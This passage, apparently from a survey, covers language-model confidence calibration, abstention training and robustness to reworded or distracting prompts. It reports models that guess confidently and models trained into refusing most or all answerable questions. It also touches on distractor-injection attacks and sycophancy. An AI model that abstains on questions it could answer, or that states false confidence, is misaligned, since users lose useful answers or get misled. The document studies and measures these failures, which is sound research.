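| Phi-4-mini | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.081 | 0.043 | 0.188 | 0.181 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.324 | 0.046 | 0.333 | 0.210 |
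| GPT-4o-mini | 0.206 | 0.199 | | 0.036 | | 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 | 0.175 | | 0.043 | | 0.133 |

These improvements in ECE are large, but a good part of them probably comes from fitting two constants on 200 labelled questions, a correction the resampling baseline did not get. On MSciNLI, a test about pairs of sentences from scientific papers, Gemma's uncorrected ECE and Brier score were both about 0.54, which implies that it was right about 45% of the time and had a confidence near 1 on almost every answer. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.45, without using any distractors, would lower the Brier score to 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, which is close to CaliDist's score of between 0.24 and 0.25.

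Temperature scaling is the fairer baseline, because it was also fitted on held-out questions. On Llama and Phi, its Brier scores were nearly as good as CaliDist's. On Qwen and Gemma, it left most of the overconfidence in place. A high enough temperature can always bring average confidence down to average accuracy, so the temperatures for those two models may have been badly fitted.

AUROC is more informative here because it depends only on the ranking. On four datasets, Qwen's uncorrected token probability scored 0.54 to 0.70 and CaliDist scored 0.64 to 0.78, a gain of 0.04 to 0.10 on each. Resampling scored 0.51 to 0.53, barely above chance. Misleading text therefore revealed some doubt that neither the token probability nor resampling showed, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall in ECE suggests.

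When models stated their confidence, CaliDist cut the four open models' average ECE by roughly 40% to 60%, depending on the model and the style of distractor. It made almost no difference on the two commercial models. GPT-4o-mini's ECE, for example, was 0.119 without correction and between 0.109 and 0.122 with it. This is a serious limitation, because users have the fewest alternatives when a company offers only text output.

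Jawad and Caragea also report lower ECE than SPUQ on two datasets. On multiple-choice algebra, however, they list the same SPUQ scores for Llama and Qwen, an ECE of 0.1188 and a Brier score of 0.2964. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely, so at least one of those entries is probably a mistake.

### Extra calls and open-ended answers

The number of extra model calls depends on the number of options. MSciNLI has four, so using one distractor per wrong option takes three extra calls, and this gave an ECE of 0.080 for Llama. The main results for asserted answers used two per wrong option, which takes six extra calls and lowered ECE to 0.058. Yahoo Answers has ten topic labels, so one distractor per wrong label takes nine extra calls and two take 18. CaliDist is supposed to need fewer calls than the resampling baseline, but 18 is more than that baseline's 15 runs.

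Most questions people ask a language model have no list of options to draw distractors from. The paper's only open-ended test is a small one on school math problems from GSM8K, using distractors that contained numbers close to the model's original answer.

| Model | Method | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncorrected | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| | Resampling | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| | CaliDist | 0.055 | 0.141 |
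| Qwen3-8B | Uncorrected | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| | Resampling | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| | CaliDist | 0.043 | 0.072 |

CaliDist has the lower ECE, but resampling has the better Brier score on both models, by a wide margin on Llama. This fits GPT-3.5's arithmetic results in the SteerConf paper. When a model's errors already vary between runs, misleading text seems to do little to improve confidence estimates.

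### Showing the model wrong options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared nine models on three sets of factual questions. The models either produced the answer themselves or chose from a list of the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. The paper reports that providing the list improved accuracy by up to 460% in relative terms and reduced ECE by up to 90%.

Adding answer options changes the task, unlike adding a sentence about a restaurant car. A model that can't recall a name may still recognise it, and pure guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. The resulting rise in accuracy can lower ECE by itself. Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of obscure questions correctly, with a confidence of 0.8 on all of them. Its ECE is 0.70. If options raise its accuracy by 460%, to 56%, its ECE falls to 0.24. Calibration improves a great deal even though the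 model's confidence stays at 0.8.

The options may also lower a model's confidence by presenting alternatives. But Chhikara's prompt can't be used to check an answer to a real question, because writing the prompt requires knowing the correct answer. CaliDist uses only the options that come with the task and keeps the model's original answer.

### Errors that survive every perturbation

Every method in this section treats a stable answer as a reliable one. But if a model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, regardless of any misleading hints or instructions about caution. CaliDist would then compute a raw score of 100 or more, as it would for a well-known fact.

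Such errors are common. In many of Jawad and Caragea's tests, roughly one in ten to one in five of the answers that distractors rarely changed were wrong. The tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested often repeated the same wrong name in every sample. Perturbation can expose some errors that resampling misses, as it did with Jay-Z's age, but nobody has measured how many of those repeated wrong names would persist under paraphrasing or misleading hints.

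CaliDist can also wrongly lower a model's confidence when the model changes a right answer because "an expert says" otherwise. The model may be weighing evidence sensibly, although CaliDist's prompts do tell it to rely on its own reasoning. Different perturbations can also give different results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, short and long runs of pseudo-words affected different questions, so an answer that stays the same with four distractors might change with a fifth.

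Instability may be a weaker sign of error in stronger models. The open models that Jawad and Caragea tested all have fewer than ten billion parameters, and their work does not settle whether much larger models would resist the distractors. If a model never changes its answer, instability is zero for its right and wrong answers alike. Training a model for consistency could have the same effect by making its errors as stable as its correct answers.

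The published tests also start from ordinary benchmark questions. Testing whether perturbation catches the errors that a changed input causes would require starting with pairs like the two train questions, where the added sentence changes the model's answer from "95" to "75", and applying the same further perturbations to both. A useful method would give "75" a clearly lower score than "95". But if the model subtracts the 20 minutes in every paraphrase, both answers will look equally reliable.

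## Abstaining when unsure

A confidence score is useful only if it affects what the system does. The simplest rule is to answer when the score is above a threshold and abstain otherwise. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain.

As with the attacks on classifiers, two numbers describe the result: coverage $c$, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk $r$, the error rate among those answers. If the system answers the set $A$ out of $N$ questions, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

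$$c = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i$$

Neither number means much alone, since a system can reach very low risk by answering almost no questions. With a threshold of 0.8, the system in the 100-answer example gives the 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and withholds the 40 at 0.6.

| Case | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no threshold | 100 | 28 | 100% | 28% |
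| Original wording, threshold 0.8 | 60 | 12 | 60% | 20% |
| Reworded, no threshold | 100 | 34 | 100% | 34% |
| Reworded, threshold 0.8 | 60 | 18 | 60% | 30% |

After the rewording, the 60 answers still have a confidence of 0.9, so the system gives all of them, and 30% are wrong instead of 20%. Someone monitoring the system can measure coverage without knowing the right answers, but coverage is still 60%, so it does not reveal the increase in errors. Raising the threshold above 0.9 would prevent these errors, but the system would then give no answers at all.

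Abstaining below a confidence threshold removes only low-confidence errors, so confident errors remain. An attack that ranks wrong answers above right ones, like Galil and El-Yaniv's, can even make the threshold accept wrong answers over right ones.

### The price of a wrong answer

The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

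$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right, $p$, is greater than the target, $t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and one with a 60% chance has 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of zero. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this target, but this is a mistake, because that penalty would make answering worthwhile from a 67% chance.

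Ordinary grading is the case $t = 0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A guess is right one time in 365, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

The two ways of grading rank the same behaviour in opposite orders, as the 100-answer example shows.

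| Policy | Ordinary grading, original wording | $t = 0.75$, original wording | $t = 0.75$, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 questions | 72 | −12 | −36 |
| Answer only the 60 at 0.9 confidence | 48 | 12 | −12 |

With ordinary grading, abstaining on the doubtful questions forfeits 24 points. With the penalty, abstaining turns a loss into a gain, but only for the original wording. After the rewording, the answers at 0.9 confidence are right 70% of the time, which is below the target, so giving them loses points. The penalty rewards a model for accurately estimating its chance of being right but doesn't provide that estimate.

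Kalai and colleagues use the argument to explain why models still guess after post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts. If developers optimise models for such tests, the models learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose printing the target and the penalty in the instructions of existing benchmarks, as some school and university entrance exams do. They argue that adding another test of made-up answers would change little because the main leaderboards would still reward guessing.

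*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves its argument about the scores, but not its claim about how they affect models. Santosh Vempala, one of its four authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same name. Some evidence fits the claim. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, found that models abstained less after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. However, Huang and colleagues increased overconfidence simply by prolonging preference training, which involves no benchmark score, so grading can't be the only cause.

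Later work also raises practical problems with the remedy. A model has to change its behaviour when the instructions state a different target, but an October 2026 paper on abstention cites evidence that it is still hard to get trained models to vary how often they answer by prompting them. A score that works well for grading can also fail as a reward for training.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

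*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for training models to abstain. The model first answers every question in a training set. R-Tuning then adds "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it got it wrong, and trains the model on the result. At test time, the model answers and then completes the sentence "I am". Its confidence score combines the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer.

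The tests compared R-Tuning with ordinary training on the same questions, using three models from the LLaMA family with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The main measure was average precision, which is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. On exam questions from subjects used in training, R-Tuning raised it from 51.9% to 68.9% for the largest model. On factual questions from new subjects, R-Tuning raised it from 64.1% to 77.3% for that model but lowered it from 78.1% to 74.6% for the middle-sized one.

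Models trained with R-Tuning also declined 87% to 99% of questions that had false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, compared with 1% to 35% for models with ordinary training. A model should decline every question in these test sets, so one that declined everything would have scored 100%.

A later test confirmed that worry. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a version of R-Tuning on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, and then gave it multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 81.7% of these correctly before the training. Afterwards it answered 10.3% correctly and abstained on 87.8%. Their version replaced doubtful answers with "I don't know", while the original method keeps the answer and adds a remark, so their version may have made the model more cautious than the original would.

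Newer methods use reinforcement learning. TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with $t = 0.5$. Gao, Huang and colleagues agree that training rewards guessing, but they found that this fixed reward can make a model abstain on every question.

This happens because training favours responses that score above the average for their group, which is all the responses sampled for one question. Early in training, when a group contains both abstentions and other responses, the others are most often all wrong. Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions are above average and become more likely. The same happens with any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer. Once the model abstains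 every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, and training no longer favours any response. In one setting, with 64 questions per training step, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

KARL bases the reward for each response on the whole group of responses to the same question. If at least one response is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward and the other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the model learns to answer better before it learns caution. In the second, every question uses the group-based reward.

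This reward can favor answering even when the model is probably wrong. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the other seven responses in a group of eight are all attempts. An attempt earns $2p - 1$ on average. Abstaining earns +1 if the other seven are all wrong and −1 otherwise, so it averages $2(1-p)^7 - 1$. Answering is better when $p > (1-p)^7$, which is true for any $p$ above about 0.20. Training therefore encourages the model to answer questions that it gets wrong almost 80% of the time. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group, so the exact threshold will differ.

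The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 58.8% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 42.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 24.8% |
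| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28.1% |

KARL made far fewer errors than the model it started from and gave slightly more right answers. But training the same model only for accuracy produced 13.6 points more right answers than KARL did, which is a lot to give up for caution. R-Tuning looks worst because it abstained on more than half of the questions, yet its remaining answers were wrong almost as often as those of the accuracy-trained model, which answered everything.

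The choice among the other three depends on the penalty for an error. With ordinary grading, the accuracy-trained model scores highest, with 56.3 points per 100 questions. If each error loses 1 point, KARL scores 26.0 and TruthRL 23.4. If each error loses 3 points, TruthRL scores 0.4 and KARL −7.4. Gao, Huang and colleagues rank KARL first, using a composite score from earlier work, but a user who needs high reliability would prefer TruthRL.

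KARL generalized to new datasets better than R-Tuning did. On the science questions that the R-Tuning model mostly refused to answer, the KARL model answered 80.0% correctly and 10.9% wrongly, compared with 81.7% and 18.0% before training.

### Doubt without labels

All of these methods need the correct answers to the training questions. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tried to do without them in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* They ranked the training questions by the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer to each one. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked questions and to repeat its own answer, right or wrong, to the rest.

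For comparison, a second version of the same recipe used labels to teach the model to abstain on the questions it had got wrong. Six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, were tested on 700 short factual questions about people and things that did not appear in the training questions. The table shows three of the six. The two abstaining versions had about the same coverage.

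| Model | Selective risk before training | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Coverage without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |

The two versions showed no statistically detectable difference on any of the six models. With 700 questions and one training run per model, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, and the team says the result doesn't prove the methods equal. The models also reach their low error rates by declining many questions, including some they could have answered correctly. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 55% of the questions correctly. After training, it answered only 38% of them and got 16.4% of those wrong, so it answered about 32% of all the questions correctly.

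Asaria and colleagues trained the model itself to abstain when unsure, so that no separate scorer has to run alongside it. They compared it with models trained in other ways, so their results don't show whether it abstains better than a plain threshold on the log-probability used to train it.

The method can't flag errors to which the model gives a high probability, and the team names these as the method's main failure. It may even make them worse, because the model learns to repeat confident wrong answers in the training set. If a distractor leads a model to answer "75" with a high token probability, this training wouldn't teach the model to doubt that answer.

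### Thresholds against trained abstention

Methods are difficult to compare because they answer different numbers of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. The paper therefore compares methods at matched coverage, by adjusting a threshold until the system answers as many questions as the model trained to abstain.

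Their paper also separates two ways of lowering the risk. A model can give better answers, or it can choose better which ones to withhold. Let $r_0$ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything. Let $g$ be the number of errors that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. Let $d$ be the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The selective risk is then exactly

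$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - g - \frac{1-c}{c}\,d$$

In the 100-answer example, 16 of the 40 withheld answers are wrong, so $d$ is 0.4. A threshold doesn't change the answers, so $g$ is 0. For the original wording, the risk is 0.28 / 0.6 − (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.20. The rewording raises $r_0$ to 0.34 and leaves $d$ at 0.4, so the risk rises to 0.30. To bring it back to 0.20 at the same coverage, the threshold would have to withhold the six new errors in place of six right answers, raising the number of wrong answers withheld from 16 to 22.

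Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with confidence thresholds applied to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B without TruthRL training, using three sets of factual questions. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% were wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on average log-probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy, which measures how widely several sampled answers spread over different meanings. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good threshold at choosing when to abstain, and its lower overall risk came from giving better answers.

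This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and then adding a threshold. The team did so with a probe that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. The table gives the average selective risk over three models and three question sets. Each row uses the coverage of the method it names. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method for abstention.

| Abstention method | Its own risk | Untrained model, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, threshold on a probe |
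|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on a model with no extra training. TruthRL came closer to matching the accuracy-trained model with a probe. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the model with the probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL had lower risk by 0.3 points on average.

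The better reason to prefer a threshold is that it can be adjusted. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds, whereas a model trained to abstain has one built-in answering rate. Retraining TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. The group comparison that drives some models to abstain constantly may help explain this, because the size of the reward hardly matters in a group made up of wrong answers and abstentions.

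Using a threshold also has drawbacks. The probe needs at least several hundred answers marked right or wrong, and semantic entropy needs extra samples for every question. Training for accuracy also damaged the confidence signals that need no labels, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, so the team had to refit the probe after training. The threshold in these comparisons was chosen to match coverage on the test questions themselves. In ordinary use, someone has to set it beforehand, and a change in how people write their questions could then alter coverage, risk or both. A model trained with a scoring-rule reward to state its confidence can also work with an adjustable threshold, but it has the same problem.

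### An added "Unknown" option

Whether a model abstains depends on the prompt as well as on its training. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models 1,000 logic problems, each with a list of facts and a conclusion to mark as true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but the team then added "Unknown" as a third option. The current version of the paper covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

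On average, the models chose the added "Unknown" option for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano was affected most. It chose "Unknown" for 69.4% of the problems in one set, and its accuracy on that set fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option made little difference on four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions.

The models chose the abstention option almost as often when "Unknown" was replaced with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", and one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models also tended to abstain on the same problems when tested again. In all three further runs, they abstained on 66% of the problems on which they had first abstained.

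When the team again removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models can answer these problems and abstain because of the prompt. This is only partly convincing, because guessing alone would get 50% right, and a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 66%. Under the scoring rule with $t = 0.75$, answering these problems would lose an average of 0.36 points each, so a cautious user would want the model to abstain on them.

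It is also unclear whether "Unknown" counts as abstaining here. In both sets of logic problems, it is a possible verdict, meaning that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that chooses it may be making a wrong claim about the problem instead of expressing doubt. When the team asked the models to explain this choice, the models attributed it to the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. If those explanations were accurate, some of these "abstentions" were errors, and possibly confident ones.

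Either way, adding the option removed many right answers, even though the facts and the correct answer stayed the same. At small sizes, base models without instruction tuning showed less of the effect, and in the Gemma 4 family it was much weaker in the larger tuned models. Someone who adds an "Unknown" button to a form should therefore measure coverage again afterward.

### Tests on changed inputs

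Most of this work measures abstention on ordinary benchmark questions. The table lists the changed or unfamiliar inputs in each method's main experiments.

| Method | Changed or unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | False premises, invented concepts, new subjects |
| KARL | New datasets, one of them multiple-choice |
| Label-free training | New people and things |
| Accuracy training with a threshold | None |
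| Instruction with a separate gate | Missing evidence, conflicting sources, pressure to answer |

None of these experiments took questions a model had answered correctly and compared coverage and selective risk before and after rewording them or adding a distractor. The false-premise tests are relevant to AbstentionBench and the impossible engineering problems, but they use only questions that should never get an answer, so they can't show how rewording or distractors affect answerable questions.

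The last row of the table is the closest to such a test. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate outside the model that can block its answer. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1. $A$ is the agreement among three sampled answers, $P$ is the similarity between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase, and $C$ is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

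$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

The main test had only 50 questions, ten in each of five conditions: answerable questions, missing evidence, conflicting sources, related but useless text, and unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident answer. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all several generations old.

When sources conflicted, the gate alone let through wrong answers to seven of the ten questions for both GPT-4o models. Each model consistently repeated one source's claim. Hintsanen reports that these answers had an $A$ of at least 0.67, a $P$ of at least 0.46 and a $C$ of at least 0.26. Even the lowest of these values give 1 − 1.39 / 3, or 0.54, which is just under the limit. Checking a paraphrase didn't help, because the model repeated the same claim under both wordings.

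With the instruction alone, both GPT-4o models caught all ten conflicts, but each also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. Combining the instruction with the gate left both models at 98% overall. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the combination raised the score from 94% to 96%, a difference of one question.

The gate made a larger difference in a second test, on 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on 62 questions, and with the gate it abstained on all 100. However, Hintsanen counted every answer as an error, even a true one. Many of these questions have well-known answers, so outside this test, refusing all 100 would withhold some useful answers.

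## Training on perturbed inputs, and guarantees

A confidence threshold withholds some of a fragile model's answers without changing the model. Developers can instead train the model on altered questions so that its answers change less often. For some kinds of image changes, researchers can prove that a prediction will stay the same.

### Three training objectives

The simplest procedure, data augmentation, adds altered copies of each training question and keeps the correct answer. Let $f_w(x)$ be the probabilities that a model with weights $w$ gives to the possible answers, $y$ the right answer, $T(x)$ a set of altered copies of $x$, and $\ell$ the loss, usually the negative log-likelihood. Training then looks for

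$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell(f_w(x), y) + \frac{1}{|T(x)|}\sum_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(f_w(x'), y)\Bigr]$$

For the train question, $T(x)$ could contain the version in capitals and the one with the restaurant car, both with the answer 95.

Adversarial training replaces the average over the copies with the worst case:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(f_w(x'), y)\Bigr]$$

Each training step searches for the altered copy of each input on which the current model does worst, then updates the weights on that copy. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) describes a common variant that uses unaltered inputs for half of each batch. This improves accuracy on ordinary inputs but usually makes the model less robust.

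Finding text that misleads a model can take dozens of model calls per question. Adversarial augmentation saves compute by searching once, before training, and then training on copies of the questions that contain this text. For example, *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a training set of prompts with an unrelated task inserted. The set excludes prompts that all the tested models solved and keeps those with mixed results.

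Consistency regularisation adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for the original and the copy disagree. A common measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with entropy $H$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

and the full loss is

$$\lambda_1\,\ell(f_w(x), y) + \lambda_2\,\ell(f_w(x'), y) + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(f_w(x), f_w(x')\bigr)$$

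where the constants $\lambda$ set the weight of each term. Suppose "95" and "75" are the only possible answers to the train question.

| Case | Probability of "95", original | Probability of "95", altered | Disagreement penalty | Average loss on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Right both times | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Wrong both times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 |

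In the last row, the model gives the wrong answer, "75", with 90% confidence both times. The penalty is zero because neither the answer nor the confidence changes. Only the loss on the right answer pushes the model towards "95", so the method needs correct labels.

Some consistency training doesn't use labels that give the correct answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the form that researchers use against sycophancy. The initial model answers a clean question, and training teaches it to give the same answer when the prompt also suggests a different one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that this reduces sycophancy, and that using the model's own responses avoids problems with outdated training data. But if the initial model answers the clean question incorrectly, training teaches it to keep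 giving that incorrect answer.

### The comparison on 52 tasks

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compares several ways of making models less sensitive to format. The comparison used eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and 52 tasks (33 classification and 19 multiple-choice) from Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks.

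The team varied capitalisation, separators, spaces and option labels. They mainly measured the spread, the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread than the baseline | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Corrects a general preference for some answers, using a batch of questions | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight models |
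| Template Ensembles | Averages the probabilities from several formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning with format augmentation | Trains a small set of added weights on examples in many formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

A fourth method, Sensitivity-Aware Decoding, penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the prompt change. It had the worst average rank for classification quality.

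Fine-tuning raised accuracy because it was the only method in the table that learned from labelled examples of the tasks. But the spread stayed about the same on six models and increased on one. Adding a consistency penalty to fine-tuning with augmentation lowered accuracy and widened the spread.

Batch Calibration corrects a model's bias towards particular answers, rather than making its confidence match its accuracy as the name suggests. For each answer, it subtracts the average log-probability over a batch, which is equivalent to dividing the probability by its typical value. Suppose a format makes a model favour "A", so that the typical values are 0.70 for A and 0.25 for B. If the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40 on one question, dividing gives 0.86 for A and 1.60 for B, so the corrected answer is B.

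The correction makes sense if A and B are right about equally often. If A is right nine times out of ten, it removes a preference that the model should have. When Seleznyov and colleagues resampled each task so that its most common class made up 90% of the examples, Batch Calibration's average rank among the five approaches, including the baseline, worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, the largest change for any of them.

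New combinations of familiar format elements made little difference after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning had added little robustness in the first place. When the training examples came from a different, general dataset, accuracy fell below the baseline, so most of the accuracy gain depended on training with examples of the tasks themselves.

The method used to read the model's answers also had a large effect. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across formats when it wrote its answers, but about 1.5 points when the team took the option with the highest probability. The written answers had to match the correct text exactly after clean-up, so some of the apparent instability may be a scoring problem like the one Karmakar and Chatterjee found.

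Two larger models varied much less. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A majority vote over several formats reduced the spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Voting requires several calls per question but no access to the model's weights or probabilities.

### Many templates and unfamiliar tasks

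In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested larger changes, using prompt templates that reword the question, restructure it and reorder the options. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with kinds of task that were absent from training.

The table gives each model's score with its worst template. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the output overlaps with the correct answer. "Many templates" means that each training batch used a single template, which varied between batches. The contrastive method also trains the model to tell apart prompts that look alike but mean different things.

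| Model | One template per dataset | Many templates | Consistency penalty | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.308 | 0.449 | 0.368 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.210 | 0.363 | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.416 | 0.462 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.470 | 0.530 |

Training on many templates greatly improved the two small models' scores with their worst templates and raised their average scores by about 0.05. More training steps alone do not explain this, because the small models scored only 0.354 and 0.242 with their worst templates after five passes over the single-template data. The same training slightly lowered the larger Llama model's score with its worst template.

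Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of performance across all methods, and was largest after training on one template. Based on their scores, averaged over the four models, the gap was about 56% of the average score after training on one template and 42% after training on many. Training on many templates therefore helped, but a user who happened to choose a bad wording would still get much worse results.

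The consistency penalty worked on familiar tasks but partly failed on unfamiliar ones. On familiar tasks, the small Llama model's probabilities diverged between templates by 0.024 with the penalty, compared with 0.109 after training on one template. On unfamiliar tasks, the model was slightly less consistent with the penalty, diverging by 0.088 compared with 0.070 after training on one template. The larger Llama model kept some of its gain on unfamiliar tasks, but training on many templates without a penalty gave similar consistency.

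These gains from varied prompts look better than those in the 52-task comparison, perhaps because the models had different prior training. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained to follow instructions, probably in many formats, whereas Sadrieh and Štefánik started from base models. Neither team measured confidence, so their results don't show whether the models became more or less confident in the answers they still got wrong.

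### Transfer to other kinds of change

Training a model on difficult paraphrases can help it answer new ones correctly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on paraphrases that kept the meaning of factual questions but tended to cause errors. The main measure was robust accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers all of its paraphrases correctly. Robust accuracy improved on the question set used for training and on another one, and also when other language models wrote the test paraphrases.

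Training on distractors seems to help without reducing accuracy on clean questions. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), researchers added distractors to arithmetic problems. Models trained with the hardest distractors had the most accurate reasoning steps, both on problems like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. This held even when the test problems contained no distractors. The test varied the number and difficulty of the distractors, so the results show transfer to other distracting text but not to typing errors or new layouts.

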